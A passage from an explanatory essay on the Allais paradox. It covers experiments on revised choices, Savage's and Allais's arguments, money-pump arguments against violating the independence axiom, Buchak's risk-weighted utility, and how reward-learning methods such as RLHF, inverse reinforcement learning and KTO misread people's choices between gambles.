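| 600 new people, same format with reminders | 10 | 2 |
| People in the last two groups who made no errors in a comprehension quiz | 16 | 0 |

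The first row shows the kind of similarity that Oprea found. As the researchers did more to help participants recognise riskless tasks, or looked only at those who understood them, the effect shrank in the riskless tasks but remained in the real gambles. In the lists they filled in, participants described at least one option as risky in 12% of riskless tasks. The difference was 23 percentage points in those tasks and 4 points in the rest. Many people seem to have shown the usual pattern in riskless tasks because they thought they were gambling.

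Arithmetic errors alone do not seem to produce the pattern. In the format closer to Oprea's, people chose the smaller payment in about 30% of riskless tasks, more often than in the main experiment, yet the common ratio effect almost disappeared. People were also more likely to report making calculations in riskless tasks than for real gambles (82% compared with 48% in the experiment with 300 people).

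In a 2025 reply to a similar re-analysis of his own data, Oprea argued that people who fail comprehension questions are generally inattentive and take shortcuts in both kinds of task, and that feedback on the quiz corrects their misunderstandings. Bernheim and colleagues answer that, if so, careful participants should show a weaker common ratio effect with real gambles too. In their data, the effect was slightly stronger among people who made no errors, at 16 percentage points against 10. In Oprea's data, by contrast, people who made errors showed somewhat stronger patterns with real gambles. The people who made no errors are also a select group, because 75% of those who used Oprea's format got at least one quiz question wrong.

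Bernheim and colleagues also looked for signs of error in the real gambles. In the main experiment, participants listed the chances and payments correctly in 89% of these tasks. The common ratio effect was 15 percentage points in those tasks and 8 in the others, so misreading the options doesn't explain it. Feeling unsure doesn't explain it either, because the effect reversed to −15 points when participants rated their confidence below 50 out of 100 and was 19 points in the other choices.

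However, low confidence was a poor sign of error. When the researchers asked another 600 people why they lacked confidence in a choice between gambles, the most common main reason was that the option they had chosen was risky. Only 22% of cases had a top-rated reason implying that the person thought they could have chosen better.

These results remove one argument for treating the common ratio effect as a mistake, but they do not prove that it reflects a considered preference. Even in riskless tasks, where the right answer is known, about a quarter of the errors came after people had listed the chances and payments correctly. People may make similar errors with real gambles, where researchers have no right answer to check against.

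### What a revised choice says about preference

All the revision experiments rely on the assumption that a person's second answer is a better guide to her preferences than her first, because she now knows more. Benjamin and colleagues accept that this isn't always true, since someone who plans to save and then gives in to temptation has usually revised her choice for the worse. They think the assumption is safest for abstract choices that people make calmly, as in these experiments.

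Even there, a change towards the axiom doesn't necessarily mean that the person has understood it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. People with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either, at 27% and 30%. If people revised their choices because they had thought them through, we would expect the better reasoners to favour the axiom more strongly. The result is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that some people defer to a rule when they find a choice difficult. One participant wrote that they had been most troubled by the choices that conflicted with the rule, and had switched them all to match it.

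A refusal to revise is also hard to interpret. In the laboratory, participants left unresolved 49% of the conflicts between their choices and stochastic dominance, although 90% had adopted that axiom and hardly anyone would knowingly choose a smaller chance of the same prize. Many probably didn't see the conflict or didn't want to spend more time on it. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last, which suggests fatigue. Others may have wanted to follow a rule in general but make an exception in a particular case, and that isn't necessarily confused.

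Revisions are most informative when people make them after reading a specific argument about their own choices. In the Osnabrück experiment, 17 people kept the Allais pattern after reading the case against it. But each argument also changed many minds. Some of the people who switched may have had no settled preference before the experimenters asked them to reconsider. If so, their second answers show which argument persuaded them rather than what they had wanted all along.

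## Is it irrational to choose this way?

The revision experiments don't settle whether the Allais pattern is irrational, because people can accept a bad argument or reject a good one. Everyone agrees that the pattern contradicts expected utility theory if only money counts as an outcome, but they disagree about whether a rational person has to obey the theory.

### How Savage corrected himself

Savage answered a version of the million-dollar choices with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. He took A* and D*, and he later wrote that he still felt drawn to both. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, retrace how he used the table of 100 tickets to talk himself out of them:

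1. If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, the two options in each pair pay the same, so his choice makes no difference.
2. He can therefore ignore those tickets, and on tickets 1 to 11 the two pairs are identical.
3. Both choices come down to whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million.
4. He would rather have the $500,000.
5. He should therefore choose A* and C*.

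Savage thought step 3 had "a claim to universality, or objectivity", but described step 4 as a matter of personal taste. Someone who would rather gamble at step 4 should keep D* and give up A*. The argument shows that a person must give up one of the two choices, but not which one.

Savage called his first answer an error, although he granted that in one sense preferences, "being entirely subjective, cannot be in error" (quoted in The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage*, 2010). Dietrich and colleagues distinguish this from the errors that behavioural economists hope to correct through public policy. To work out what a person really wants, those economists need to find a fault, such as inattention, in how she formed a particular preference. Savage found no such fault. His liking for D* and his liking for the sure $500,000 were both intuitive reactions to different descriptions of the gambles,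 and he revised the first to agree with the second. So a person can reason her way to obeying the axiom, but an onlooker who knows only that she has broken it can't tell which choice she should correct.

Savage's table is one of several ways to assign prizes to tickets. According to Mongin, Hagen pointed out in 1972 that D* has the same odds if it wins on tickets 91 to 100. C* still wins on tickets 1 to 11, so the two options now match only on tickets 12 to 90, and ignoring those tickets no longer makes the second choice look like the first. But this objection helps only people who care which tickets win, perhaps because they fear regret. People who care only about the odds should like D* equally well in both arrangements. If they come to prefer C* because of Savage's table, they should also prefer it in Hagen's arrangement.

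### Allais's reasonable person

Allais thought that a rational person choosing under risk need only rank her options consistently, use objective probabilities where they exist, and never prefer a lottery to one that dominates it. Someone can choose A* and D* and still meet all three requirements. His opponents could answer that he had just picked a weaker definition of rationality than theirs, so Allais also proposed an "experimental definition", which meant studying the choices of people generally considered rational. Mongin likes the idea but doubts that academic reputation, which Allais relied on, is a good way to find such people. He would look instead for people whose final choices fit the general rules they endorse.

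Allais gave two reasons why a prudent and reasonable person might choose A* and D*. One is that A* guarantees a fortune. The other is that the parts of a lottery can complement each other. An 11% chance of $1 million makes the $1 million certain if the other 89% also pays $1 million, but it is only a small chance of a fortune if the other 89% pays nothing.

Samuelson had argued against this view at the Paris conference. He said that if two lotteries pay the same when a draw goes one way, a preference between them can depend only on what they pay when it goes the other way. Allais replied that this describes the situation after the draw has ruled out part of each lottery, but the person must choose before the draw, when all the parts still belong together. An obvious difficulty for Allais is that a left shoe complements a right shoe because someone can wear both, while only one lottery ticket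 will be drawn.

A guarantee can still be useful before the draw because it helps a person plan. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong forum post that defends the Allais pattern, notes that ruling out an outcome saves a person from preparing for it. But this reason applies only if she has something to prepare, and supporters of expected utility can count easier planning among the benefits of A*.

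The post argues that a person should judge her whole exposure to risk at once, because someone with a large safety net can safely gamble more. The same commenter objected that the Allais pattern is the opposite, since people play safe when the shared outcome is $1 million and gamble when it is nothing.

Morlat's example from the conference tests whether the argument depends on certainty. It replaces the worst outcome with death by guillotine:

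| Option | Guillotine | Smaller prize | Larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer, first pair | 1% | 49% chance of 1,000 francs | 50% chance of 2,000 francs |
| Riskier, first pair | 2% | 48% chance of 1,000 francs | 50% chance of 1,000,000 francs |
| Safer, second pair | 49% | 1% chance of 1,000 francs | 50% chance of 2,000 francs |
| Riskier, second pair | 50% | none | 50% chance of 1,000,000 francs |

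Morlat reported that many reasonable people take the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, where the risks of death seem much the same. But the riskier option adds exactly one chance in a hundred of death in both pairs. The fact that 49% and 50% feel alike explains the choice but doesn't justify it. Allais's appeal to a guarantee is a better defence, but it covers fewer cases and doesn't apply here, because neither safer option guarantees survival.

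Mongin concludes that Allais's reasons show at most that a rational person may choose A* and D*. Allais sometimes wanted to make the stronger claim that obeying expected utility theory could be irrational for a very prudent person.

### Can someone exploit a person who chooses A and D?

Supporters of the independence axiom also argue that people who violate it can lose money and get nothing in return. The disappointment-averse person, who counts disappointing outcomes double, values A at $3,000, B at about $2,667, C at about $429 and D at about $444. Suppose she holds C as a two-stage ticket, with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage that pays $3,000 for sure.

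1. A seller offers, for $10, to change the second-stage prize to B. This turns her ticket into D, which is worth nearly $16 more to her, so she accepts.
2. If she reaches the second stage, the seller offers to change B back into A for $100. She prefers A to B by about $333, so she accepts again.

She loses $10 if she doesn't reach the second stage, and gets $3,000 minus $110 if she does. If she had refused both offers, she would have kept C and paid nothing. On average, the two trades cost her $35.

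An essay on the website Read the Sequences describes a similar scheme with a choice between $24,000 and a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000. The victim pays a penny to throw a switch one way and later another penny to throw it back, ending up two cents poorer with the switch in its original position.

The scheme works only if she treats the two-stage ticket as the same thing as C. Most people probably don't. When the choice came in stages, most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents took the safer option, so they would presumably have refused the seller's first offer.

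She can also protect herself by thinking ahead. If she knows she will later trade B for A, she can see that paying the first $10 only gets her C again at a higher price. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts this reply but gives another argument that applies even to people who think ahead.

Applied to the $3,000 choices, it starts with someone who holds D as a two-stage ticket, with a 25% chance of reaching B. She knows that if she reaches B, she will be able to swap it for A at no charge and will want to. So if she does nothing now, her ticket amounts to C. The seller offers to cancel the later swap for $10, which would leave her with D less $10. She values that at about $434 and C at about $429, so she pays, although she could have kept D for nothing by refusing both offers.

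The LessWrong post originally said that people who plan around their future choices in this way are safe from exploitation. Elliott Thornley replied that they are exploitable by the usual definition, because they knowingly pay for something they could have kept for free. The author agreed and added a correction. Still, paying to remove a future option isn't always foolish. Someone trying to stop smoking may pay to have no cigarettes in the house. But she would usually admit to having conflicting desires, whereas Allais's defenders say that nothing is wrong with the Allais preferences.

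The million-dollar choices need a different argument, because someone who prefers A* to B* and D* to C* may have no preference between $1 million and the gamble G (ten chances in eleven of $5 million). Gustafsson adds a coin toss, adapting an idea from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Suppose the person will receive C* if a fair coin lands heads and B* if it lands tails. After the toss, she can pay $200 to swap C* for D*, or B* for A*. If each preference is worth at least $200 to her, she will pay either way.

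But an even chance of C* or B* gives her a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and an even chance of D* or A* gives her the same odds. If she thinks ahead, she expects to pay $200 without improving her odds. When the seller asks for $100 before the toss to withdraw the later offers, she agrees, and so pays $100 to keep the lottery she started with.

Gustafsson gave related arguments earlier in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, where he acknowledges that the forms of independence strong enough to yield expected utility theory need notably stronger assumptions than the weakest form. The case against choosing A and D is therefore better supported than the case for the full axiom.

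### Sticking to a plan

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that a person must satisfy the independence axiom if she follows through on her plans and, at each stage, considers only what can still happen. The LessWrong post points out that she can follow through on her plans while also considering outcomes that are no longer possible. She can then break independence without ever paying a needless fee.

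Edward McClennen defended one way of doing this, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person who holds the two-stage version of D decides at the start to keep it. She refuses to pay $10 to cancel the later swap, and if she reaches B, she turns down A because she planned to. She ends up with D and pays nothing.

Gustafsson rejects this approach, and Thornley summarises the objection as a dilemma. If the resolute person still prefers A to B when she turns A down, she is acting against her own preference, which seems a poor way to get what she wants. If she no longer prefers A to B, she has changed her preferences, and that doesn't defend the ones she started with.

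Machina objected to the exploitation argument by denying that a rational person must ignore risks she has already run. On his view, she may prefer A to B when offered just the two, but prefer B to A after surviving a 75% chance of getting nothing. Her preferences haven't changed, because they always applied to the whole gamble, including the part that is over. The LessWrong post's author gave Thornley a similar answer.

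An example from the forum debate makes this less strange. A parent has one car to give and two children, and would rather toss a coin than choose between them. After one child wins the toss, the parent gives that child the car instead of tossing again, even though either child could still receive it. The earlier toss still matters because it gave both children a fair chance.

Gustafsson assumes instead that what a person should choose depends only on the parts of the decision that are still ahead. The commenter who thought the post had the Allais pattern backwards defended this assumption by saying that anyone who rejects it passes up an option that would better satisfy her preferences in her present circumstances. But that defense works only if she doesn't care about the risks she has already run, which Machina disputes.

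A more serious problem for Machina is deciding which past risks count. The person who prefers A, a sure $3,000, to B has already faced countless other risks, including the risk that nobody would ever make her the offer. If all of them counted, A would be one lucky outcome of a much longer gamble, and she would have no more reason to play safe than she has in choosing between C and D. She therefore needs a rule for when the gamble began. Without one, two people with the same money, tastes and options ahead of them could rationally choose differently, depending on where each started counting.

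### Does disappointment change the outcome?

One can also defend the Allais pattern without giving up the independence axiom, by describing the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $3,000 may feel much worse than winning nothing on a ticket that was likely to lose. If so, the two are different outcomes, and the theory allows them to have different utilities.

Suppose a person's utility is the number of dollars she wins, except that winning nothing after giving up a sure sum feels as bad to her as losing d dollars. B is then worth 0.8 × $4,000 − 0.2d, or $3,200 − 0.2d, which is less than the $3,000 from A if d is more than $1,000. Choosing D doesn't involve giving up a sure sum, so D is still worth $800, compared with $750 for C. She can therefore choose A over B and D over C and still maximise expected utility.

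This also protects her from the first exploitation scheme. In the two-stage version, if she keeps C and reaches the second stage, she gets $3,000 for sure. Switching to D adds a 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% chance of the painful kind of loss, and avoiding that is worth more than $50 to her. She therefore values the two-stage D less than C and refuses the first offer.

The million-dollar choices require much stronger feelings, because B* has only a 1% chance of paying nothing. If losing after giving up a sure million subtracts an extra d units of utility, a person can prefer both A* and D* only if

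0.11u₁ + 0.01d > 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁.

For someone with square root utility, the disappointment d must be at least eleven times the utility of $1 million. Even if $5 million is worth only 1.2 times as much to her as $1 million, d must be greater than the whole benefit of winning $1 million. Some people might feel that strongly about losing a guaranteed fortune, but ordinary disappointment doesn't seem to be enough.

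The LessWrong post objects that this defence makes the theory impossible to refute. If every feature of a person's situation can count as part of the outcome, any set of choices can be made consistent with the axiom. The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Disappointment probably passes this test because it is unpleasant, but the colour of the winning ticket normally doesn't. This restriction is a problem for people who want the axioms to be a purely formal standard of consistency, because they must decide which feelings and features are worth caring about before they can say whether someone is inconsistent.

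Experimenters could also test the appeal to disappointment. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested giving the prizes to a good cause and never telling the chooser the outcome. She could not then be disappointed, so if people still made the same choices, disappointment could not be the reason. One person replied that they would still choose A* and D*, because they would want a charity to be sure of its million. Two people in the discussion wanted to see such an experiment, but neither knew of one.

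### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the Allais pattern without appealing to feelings. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational person may care about the guaranteed minimum and the spread of possible outcomes for their own sake. For outcomes ordered from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, a lottery's risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

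This is the rank-dependent formula, with a risk function r in place of the weighting function. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, so that it lies below p, a person gives improvements less weight than their probability, which makes her cautious even if her utility function is a straight line.

Buchak uses the formula as a standard of rational choice rather than a description of behaviour. The function r expresses how willing the person is to risk a worse result for the chance of a better one, not a mistake about probabilities.

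The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a simple argument for expected utility, which is that a good decision rule should consider every outcome an act might have and weigh each in proportion to its probability. Buchak accepts that every outcome matters but denies that the weights must be proportional. Utilities represent how much a person wants each outcome, and probabilities represent how likely she thinks each one is. Buchak thinks neither determines how much a chance of the best result should make up for a risk of the worst, since the person will receive only one of the outcomes, not their average.

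Not every cautious risk function produces the Allais pattern. The function r(p) = p² can't produce it in the $3,000 choices, whatever the person's utilities, because r(0.8) and r(0.2)/r(0.25) are both 0.64. It does produce the pattern in the million-dollar choices if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to the person as $1 million, as it is for the person with square root utility. The function r(p) = p/(2 − p) can produce the pattern in the $3,000 choices. If utility equals dollars, someone with this risk function gives A, B, C and D the same values as the disappointment-averse person does, and so chooses A and D.

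She is open to the same exploitation. As Gustafsson notes, Buchak accepts that a rational person never chooses a dominated lottery, so she can't escape his argument by rejecting that premise. Defenders of her theory have to question another premise, such as the claim that past risks no longer matter.

*REU maximizers choose dominated options* discusses Rhoda, a person for whom the million-dollar choices offer 1,000 units of utility as the middle prize and 2,000 as the top one. If her risk function is p², her scores are:

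| Option | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|
| A* | 1,000 |
| B* | 990.1 |
| C* | 12.1 |
| D* | 20 |

She prefers A* and D*. Suppose that, before she chooses between A* and B*, someone offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is among numbers 1 to 11. If it isn't, both options pay the same. If it is, A* gives her 1,000 units for sure, while B* gives her a 10 in 11 chance of 2,000 units, which scores about 1,653, so she would switch to B*.

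She prefers A* now but expects that the free information would make her switch to B*, so she would pay a small amount not to hear it. She would do better on every ticket if she listened, kept A* whatever she heard and saved the fee, but she can't expect herself to follow that plan unless she is resolute.

In Buchak's theory, a person's choices also depend on whether she considers gambles one at a time or together. Take the person with r(p) = p/(2 − p) and utility equal to dollars. She prefers A to B however much money she already has, so if she faces the choice 100 times and judges each one separately, she ends up with $300,000. But she would value 100 plays of B as a single package at about $314,000. An expected utility maximiser who would turn down B at every level of wealth would also turn down the package.

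Stuart Armstrong made a related point on LessWrong in 2009. When someone faces many independent lotteries whose results add up, and none is too variable, the total becomes relatively predictable. Even a person who rejects the independence axiom then has good reason to choose by the average. The argument doesn't apply to a single chance at a fortune, like the one in the million-dollar choices.

The LessWrong post objects that gains often compound instead of adding up. It favours ergodicity economics, developed by Ole Peters and collaborators, in which a person maximises how fast her wealth grows. This amounts to using the logarithm of wealth when gains compound and plain dollars when they add up. But B* ranks above A* on both measures for practically everyone.

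### What each side has to assume

Gustafsson's argument against people who choose A and D depends on several premises, and each defence of their choices rejects at least one.

| Premise | Who can reject it |
|---|---|
| A lottery played in stages is worth the same as a one-stage lottery with the same final chances. | People who would feel more disappointed at losing in the second stage |
| What a person should choose depends only on what can still happen. | Machina, and anyone else who thinks past risks still matter |
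| At each stage, a rational person acts on the preference she has then, and she expects this when she plans. | McClennen |
| It is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. | People who think it reasonable to pay to prevent their own later choices |
| Preferences are irrational if they would lead to exploitation in some possible situation, even one that never arises. | People who judge preferences only by the situations they expect to face |

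The last premise is less demanding than it sounds, because the imaginary seller only reveals a conflict between what a person wants from the whole gamble and what she will want partway through it. That conflict exists even if nobody tries to profit from it. But it doesn't follow that she should resolve it by obeying the independence axiom.

Someone who cares only about money, treats staged and one-stage lotteries alike and makes each choice afresh has no good defence for choosing A and D. The easiest of these three assumptions to give up is the one about stages. A person can avoid paying these fees by choosing D as a plain lottery and C when the same chances come in stages. She then has to explain why the stages matter to her. Disappointment is a reasonable explanation for a 20% risk of losing $3,000, but a much less convincing one for a 1% risk of losing $1 million.

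## What does an AI system learn from people who choose this way?

Many people choose A and D, whether or not they can defend doing so, and developers train AI systems on people's choices. Such a system infers what people value from their choices, using a model of how people choose. The usual model is expected utility with random error. If people's choices don't fit that model, the system can assign the wrong values to outcomes.

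### How a system infers rewards from choices

The aim is to find a reward function, which gives each outcome a numerical score for the system to maximise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare two answers and pick the better one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the standard method assumes that a person prefers the first answer with probability

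1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. Developers then adjust the reward function to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. This is the logistic model of choice noise, with rewards in place of utilities.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from people's actions rather than from their comparisons of answers. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, or Boltzmann rational. This means that the probability of a person choosing an action is proportional to e^(θR), where R is the action's expected reward and θ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If θ is 0, the person chooses at random.

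When people compare chatbot responses, they usually choose between two finished answers, so the choice involves no lottery and the Allais pattern can't arise. It can arise when people compare actions with uncertain results, such as investments, medical treatments or a robot's possible routes. Scoring each of these actions by its expected reward assumes expected utility theory.

### Fitting one reward function to A and D

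Suppose a system observes equal numbers of choices between A and B and between C and D. As in Kahneman and Tversky's survey, 80% of people choose A and 65% choose D. Let winning nothing have a reward of 0, and let r₃ and r₄ be the rewards of $3,000 and $4,000, measured in units of noise. The gap in expected reward between A and B is

g = r₃ − 0.8r₄.

The gap between C and D is 0.25r₃ − 0.20r₄, which is g/4. The model therefore predicts that people choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)) and C with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/4)).

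To match the 80% who choose A, g must be about 1.39. To match the 35% who choose C, it must be about −2.48. The first figure requires r₃/r₄ to be above 0.8 and the second requires it to be below 0.8, so no pair of rewards fits both. The value that makes the whole set of choices most probable is about 1.08, which gives these predictions:

| Choice | Observed share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
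| A over B | 80% | 75% |
| C over D | 35% | 57% |

The system wrongly predicts which gamble most people choose in the second pair. More choices of the same kind would not fix this. Allowing extra noise in the second pair would not fix it either, because noise could lower the predicted share for C to 50% but no further.

The first pair has more influence on the result because any change in the rewards moves the gap between A and B four times as far as the gap between C and D. With these shares, choices between C and D would have to outnumber choices between A and B by more than eight to one for g to be negative. The system would then predict that most people choose B as well as D. What it learns about the value of money therefore depends on which gambles the developers happened to ask about.

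A misfit like this doesn't prove that any individual has inconsistent preferences, since random error in a group of cautious and bold people can also produce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also warns that fitting one reward function to many people's comparisons can amount to an unstated rule for weighing their interests against each other.

### How certainty distorts the inferred values

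A developer who tests the system on C and D will at least notice the problem, but data that come only from choices with a sure option may show no sign of it.

Suppose someone follows cumulative prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates and chooses without noise. On her value function, $4,000 is worth 29% more than $3,000. Because she gives extra weight to certainty, she finds a sure $3,000 exactly as good as a 94% chance of $4,000. A system that assumes expected utility infers that $3,000 is worth 94% as much to her as $4,000, so it estimates that $4,000 is worth only 6% more than $3,000.

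The error goes the other way if the system learns only from choices between unlikely gains. She finds a 25% chance of $3,000 as good as a 14.8% chance of $4,000, because her weighting function is fairly flat in that range.

| Source of the estimate | r₃/r₄ | Extra value of $4,000 over $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between a sure $3,000 and a chance of $4,000 | 0.94 | 6% |
| Choices between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a smaller chance of $4,000 | 0.59 | 69% |
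| Her own value function | 0.78 | 29% |

Each system reproduces the choices it was trained on, but the two estimates of how much she values the extra $1,000 differ by a factor of more than ten. The mistake also affects decisions without risk. For example, the first system would give little value to waiting or working to get her $4,000 when $3,000 was available at once.

### Systems that allow for attitudes to risk

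An obvious remedy is to give the system a better model of how people choose. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter estimates and only the noise level fitted to the data, cumulative prospect theory predicts that 82% choose A and 42% choose C. It gets both majorities right, though the percentages don't match exactly.

Researchers have been building attitudes to risk into inverse reinforcement learning for about a decade. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) modelled people as learning from experience while judging outcomes as gains or losses. They showed how to infer the shape of a person's value function from behaviour, and applied the method to a simple grid world and a model of ride-sharing passengers facing price changes.

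Another approach assumes that a person considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each action by its worst expected result. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work in which each observed action rules out part of this set. The Ellsberg paradox, in which people avoid bets with unknown odds, motivated the approach, but worst-case reasoning can also produce the Allais pattern. For example, a person might treat an 80% chance as 67%, a 25% chance as 14.3% and a 20% chance as 11.1%. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she chooses A and D.

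These methods need informative data. In one of the earlier driving experiments, the system had ruled out almost none of the possible probabilities for one participant. Chen and colleagues had the system create situations in which a person's response was likely to rule out more of them.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, tested cumulative prospect theory in an online study where 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost them a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating had the better expected result. Cumulative prospect theory predicted these choices better than the noisily rational model did. When the chance was 95%, the two models did about equally well.

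In another task, people built towers of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for sure, while an unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, so the noisily rational model predicted that people would build it. Most of the 50 people in an online study preferred the stable tower. In a laboratory study, ten people built the stable tower in 75% of trials, and they finished faster when the robot used cumulative prospect theory to predict their choices.

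These experiments support modelling attitudes to risk, but they don't test cumulative prospect theory's explanation of the Allais paradox. The noisily rational robot modelled people as caring only about expected points. Someone with square root utility would also choose the stable tower, so that choice doesn't contradict expected utility theory. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, cumulative prospect theory actually favours the unstable tower, because it gives a 20% chance a weight of 26%. The robot that used cumulative prospect theory predicted people well because it fitted the theory's parameters to their choices. It was also given the rewards in advance, so it only had to predict behaviour.

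### Learning rewards and risk attitudes together

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested whether a system could learn the rewards as well. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. The robot had seven possible actions, and the researchers simulated each one 50 times in each scene to find its range of results. The reward depended on five features:

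- distance from pedestrians
- how far pedestrians had to deviate
- progress towards the goal
- smoothness of the path
- number of collisions

Simulated people then compared pairs of actions. Some followed expected utility theory, and others followed cumulative prospect theory with either standard or stronger attitudes to risk. One learning system assumed that people follow expected utility theory, while the other estimated the parameters of cumulative prospect theory along with the rewards.

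The researchers measured regret, meaning how much worse the learned model's choice of action was than the simulated person's own. Each system did better when its assumption was correct. When the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, the system that assumed it had substantially lower regret than the other, and its regret kept falling as the number of comparisons grew. Tung and colleagues plot these results over five runs but give no numerical values for regret.

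The experiment shows that the wrong model of choice can lead an AI system to worse actions, but it gives little evidence of how much worse they would be with real people. The better system had an advantage because it used the same theory that generated the data. The simulated people also disliked losses two or three times as much as they liked equal gains, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from weighting probabilities. Regret compares actions, so low regret doesn't prove that the system recovered the right reward for each feature.

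### What KTO takes from prospect theory

Prospect theory has also influenced the training of language models, but mostly through the part that doesn't explain the Allais paradox. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a model on answers labelled only as good or bad. The method borrows the theory's value function, including the reference point, but not the probability weighting function, which produces the choices of A and D. Ethayarajh and colleagues left weighting out because people don't see all the answers a model might give or how probable each one is.

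KTO also changes the value function. Gains and losses depend on how much more likely the model has become to give a particular answer than it was before this training, rather than on amounts of money. A logistic curve replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function, which caused numerical problems. Developers can weight good and bad answers differently, but the default weights are equal, so the standard version has no loss aversion.

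In tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization, a popular method that learns from pairs of answers. In one comparison, it raised the score on a set of maths problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. These results are evidence that KTO trains models well, but they don't show that its formula describes how people value answers.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added probability weighting to KTO and two other training methods. They argue that people overestimate how often a model produces extreme answers, and that training should reflect this. With suitable data, models trained this way learned about as well from answers collected in advance as from fresh ones, and up to six times faster. However, they assumed, without testing it, that people distort these probabilities in the same way as the odds of winning money. Neither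 KTO nor *Humanline* infers what people value from their choices between gambles.

### Why the same choices can fit different values

Even a system that predicts choices perfectly may be wrong about what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns rewards into behaviour, including any biases. They prove that every reward function fits a person's behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are.

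More data can't solve this problem, because the theorem already assumes that the system knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Nor can we simply pick the least complicated explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person values nothing and acts by a fixed rule.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and does it perfectly.
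- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Any sensible explanation of a person's choices also has an opposite of similar complexity, in which the person wants the reverse and consistently acts against it. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that these arguments hold for reasonable measures of complexity. They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they plan, which it can't learn from behaviour alone.

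Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether fairly weak assumptions would be enough. They simulated people moving around small grids in which some squares were rewarding and others harmful. Some were short-sighted, some were tempted by nearby rewards, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. The researchers used a neural network to try to learn both how the simulated people planned and what their rewards were.

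The table shows how much a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could earn. Each figure is an average over twelve kinds of simulated person.

| What the system assumed | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| People choose perfectly | 67.0% |
| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Unknown planner, but known rewards for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Unknown planner, but people are close to optimal | 85.0% or 86.4%, depending on the training procedure |
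| Unknown planner, with neither assumption | −3.9% or 2.6%, depending on the training procedure |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the system had some information about people's rewards or competence. When the simulated people chose perfectly, a neural network with known rewards to learn from did worse than an exact model of planning, earning 86.9% compared with 98.1%.

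None of the simulated people gave extra weight to certainty, but the same approach could apply to the Allais pattern. If a system already knew how much a person valued some prizes, it might estimate her weighting function from her choices between gambles over those prizes, then use that function to interpret her other choices. This would work only if she weighted chances the same way each time. Shah and colleagues call a similar assumption in their own work very strong. It looks doubtful here because describing C and D in stages changed which one most people chose, and people ranked the options differently when they priced them than when they chose between them.

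*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to choose well. If we assume only that her average shortfall from the best fixed strategy eventually disappears, we can generally infer only her preferred action in each situation, not how she ranks the others or how strongly she prefers one to another. If we instead assume a particular form of noise in her choices, such as Boltzmann rationality, we can also estimate the rewards, with an accuracy that depends on how often she visits each situation. The size of the inferred rewards therefore depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise.

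*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) separates a person's attitude to risk from her rewards. The method takes the rewards as known and infers a utility function for the total reward. Many utility functions usually fit the same behaviour, and some make wrong predictions in new environments. Observing the person in several environments rules out some of these functions. But the model assumes that she maximises expected utility, so no amount of observation would let it explain a preference for both A and D.

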